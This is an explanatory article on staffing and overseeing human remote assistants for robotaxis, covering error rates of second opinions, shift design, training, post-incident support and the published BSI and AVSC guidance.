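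Survey researchers know that some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so a neutrally worded question should influence the answer less. In Austin, though, that tendency would have produced the safe answer, so wording alone may not explain the mistake. A plan proposed by the software can be as suggestive as a leading question. Approving it is quicker than drawing a new one, but an assistant may accept a plausible plan without checking it.

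Video replay helps with problems that a live view can't show. Koopman's examples are a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier and something that might be under its tires. A 15-second replay delays the answer by 15 seconds, so it makes sense when a car has just hit something but not when a delivery truck is blocking a lane.

Screen layout also matters. Rudin and colleagues recommend putting the important information in one window, with a clear statement of the problem and the relevant checklist. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which alerts scattered around the cockpit added to the crews' workload. They also describe a proposed workstation for remote assistants with seven screens, which seems to conflict with that advice. Tests with remote assistants could show whether they find the extra screens useful or distracting.

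### A second opinion

For the most dangerous questions, a company could require two assistants to agree before the car goes. If each answers wrongly 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of cases (0.02 × 0.02), or 40 in 100,000.

But two people looking at the same glare may make the same mistake. If *e* is each person's error rate and *s* is the share of errors with a common cause, the chance that both are wrong is approximately

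*se* + [(1 − *s*)*e*]².

If a tenth of errors have a common cause, both assistants are wrong in 0.2% + (1.8%)², or about 0.23%, of cases. The second opinion still reduces the error rate by a factor of nearly nine, compared with 50 if the errors were independent. A third assistant would add almost nothing, because the common errors alone account for 0.2%.

The last column of the table uses the earlier school bus example. The software initially estimates a 60% chance that the signals are active, and it should go only if that estimate falls below about 1%.

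| Share of errors with a common cause | Both assistants wrong | Chance the signals are active after two "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| One tenth | 0.23% | 0.4% |
| Half | 1.01% | 1.5% |
| All | 2% | 3% |

A second opinion makes it reasonable for the car to go only if fewer than about a third of errors have a cause common to both assistants. Nobody has published that share for remote assistants. A company could reduce it by hiding the first assistant's answer from the second and showing the second a different camera view or a replay.

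Research in hospitals suggests that adding a second checker may not reduce errors. In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give children more than 5,000 doses of medicine. Where hospital policy required a second check, it was very rarely independent, because the second nurse nearly always knew what answer to expect. These checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with a single check.

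The delay depends on when the second assistant gets the question. If an answer takes 10 seconds on average, asking one person after the other adds 10 seconds. Asking both at once adds about 5 seconds, assuming answer times vary widely (an exponential distribution) and both people are free. There would also be more needless waits, because one mistaken "Yes" is enough to hold a car. In the example where the assistants share a tenth of their errors, needless waits would rise from 2% to 3.8% of cases in which the signals are off.

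Second opinions require few extra staff if the company uses them selectively. If 2% of the 1,500 requests an hour needed one, and each took a minute, the extra work would occupy half of one assistant's time. Double-checking every request would occupy 25 extra assistants. In the earlier blackout example, a second opinion for each request from the 500 affected cars would raise the number of assistants needed from 121 to 221, when only 70 are on duty. The cars would need another way to deal with dark traffic signals.

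### Training and shifts

Rudin and colleagues recommend that assistants practice in simulation before moving to live work under close supervision. They suggest building exercises from real cases in which assistants felt unsure. Some exercises should also be unannounced, because surprise troubled Casner's pilots. Frequent software updates make the training harder to keep current, because the situations that are difficult for the car soon change.

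US airline dispatchers offer a model for certifying robotaxi assistants. They have to pass an oral and practical test, and they fail if they fall short on any one task. Under the same standard, an assistant who made errors with school buses would fail, even if they handled blocked lanes quickly.

Rudin and colleagues also want assistants to know the areas they serve, including where construction and poor phone reception cause trouble. But dividing assistants into separate local teams would make more cars wait, as in the earlier staffing example. A company could avoid most of these extra waits by sending requests to local specialists first, and to any other free assistant when the specialists are busy.

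Long and late shifts are a familiar risk in other industries. Step Change in Safety's *Personal Exposure Limit Safety Moment*, written for offshore oil and gas workers, advises employers to shorten particularly demanding shifts and to avoid safety-critical work at night and toward the end of long shifts. Robotaxis run all night, so their companies can't simply follow this advice. One solution is to pass the work between time zones so that everyone works during the day. At 2 a.m. in Phoenix, it is 5 p.m. in Manila. A tired assistant in Arizona isn't obviously safer than an alert one in the Philippines, though Senator Markey's concerns about overseas assistants are reasonable.

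Rotating between tasks can help with boredom. Switching from camera views to phone calls may give a person's visual attention time to recover, according to research that Rudin and colleagues cite. Doing both at once tends to slow people down and reduce their situation awareness, so the side task should stop when a request arrives.

Handovers also take time. Space shuttle controllers overlapped for an hour between shifts to explain what was happening. With three shifts a day, the same overlap would add 12.5% to a company's staff hours. An assistant who takes each request from a queue probably needs much less time, perhaps only enough for a short briefing on the weather, road closures and software faults.

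### After a serious incident

An assistant or safety driver who has just seen someone badly hurt should stop work immediately, while someone else takes over their vehicles. This protects the operator and other road users, who would otherwise depend on someone in shock. Serious crashes are rare, so this would seldom interrupt work, but it is possible only if the company has a spare person on every shift.

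Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against offering psychological support as a single session in which people relive a traumatic event soon afterward, because trials did not show that this prevents PTSD. It recommends monitoring people with milder symptoms and offering trauma-focused therapy to those who need it. For a robotaxi company, this would mean giving operators paid time off, checking in with them within a month, and making treatment available from someone outside their chain of command. Contractors should get the same support, since they may otherwise lose pay if they ask for time off.

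Operators also need to be able to report mistakes without automatic punishment. Aviation has allowed this since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Rudin and colleagues recommend a similar approach, known as just culture, in which a panel considers how the system contributed to a mistake before deciding whether the employee needs coaching. A company can't promise that the police will take the same approach.

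A fair investigation should also check whether the operator was exhausted. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, tells its investigators to ask whether someone reporting fatigue has worked more than 60 hours in seven days. They then calculate a fatigue score for the day in question from 21 days of shifts and breaks. An operator who gave a wrong answer in the tenth hour of a sixth consecutive shift may be less to blame than whoever wrote the schedule.

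### What the published guidance covers

Two bodies have published guidance on remote vehicle operation, and neither can force a company to follow it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued the second version of its Flex 1887 guide, *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles*, in January 2025. The guide applies to people who monitor, assist or drive a vehicle remotely. It covers how to select, train and manage them, how to check and maintain their competence, and how to design their workstations. A companion guide, Flex 1886, deals with the technical system.

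BSI limits Flex 1887 to development testing and advanced trials before early deployment. Its scope leaves a serious gap for a company with thousands of cars in commercial service, because problems such as a surge in requests may not appear in a small trial.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published its first guidance on remote assistance in 2023. AVSC (2023) describes how remote assistance works and gives examples of what might prompt a request and what data an assistant might receive. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, part of the United Nations' work on vehicle rules, would cite the 2023 guidance as a resource. In August 2026 the consortium added guidance on training, qualification, assessment and human factors. AVSC (2026) lists increasing public trust among its aims, which is a little worrying in a safety document because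 a company can increase trust without making the work safer.

Critics object to the view of the job behind such guidance. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* quotes Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, as saying that a remote assistant "is just providing information." BSI (2023) similarly excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance.

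Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that some of these answers are life-and-death decisions, such as whether a car can safely move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. The objection is convincing for that kind of question, but much less so for a request to check whether a cabin is clean.

Rudin and colleagues recommend treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks. This seems the right default, and it is notable because self-driving companies helped produce the report. Companies would have to test an assistant's screen and questions as carefully as the car's brakes.

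### Doing without the person

A more radical solution is to remove the human's supervisory role. In cars, one way to do this is to have the person drive while the machine watches for mistakes. Automatic emergency braking already works this way, and IIHS research has found that it cuts rear-end crashes by about half. The driver stays in practice and boredom doesn't affect the monitoring, but the driver gets no break from driving.

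A robotaxi has no driver to fall back on, so without remote assistants it would need a rule for each kind of uncertainty:

| What the car is unsure about | What it could do alone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a school bus has active signals | Wait until the bus leaves | A short delay |
| Whether a traffic light is working | Treat it as a four-way stop | Risk from drivers who see a green light |
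| How to pass a blocked lane | Turn around or wait | A longer trip, or a stranded car |
| Whether someone is under the car | Stay still | The car may block rescuers |

These rules would work well for some questions, such as the one about the school bus. Companies can also gradually reduce the need for help. Motional, for example, uses its assistants' guidance to train its software.

Removing the assistants could require more people, however. If 5% of the 1,500 hourly requests in the earlier example left a car stranded, and a field worker needed 30 minutes to reach and move each one, about 38 field workers would be busy at any moment, compared with 25 assistants. Removing the assistants would save labor only if fewer than about 3% of requests left a car stranded.

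Koopman expects robotaxis to need people throughout this decade and probably the next. Shi and colleagues describe remote operation as a bridge to driverless services, though they say a future remote operator might itself be automated. A second computer with different training could catch some of the first one's errors, but it could miss the same ones if both had learned from similar examples or relied on the same dirty camera.
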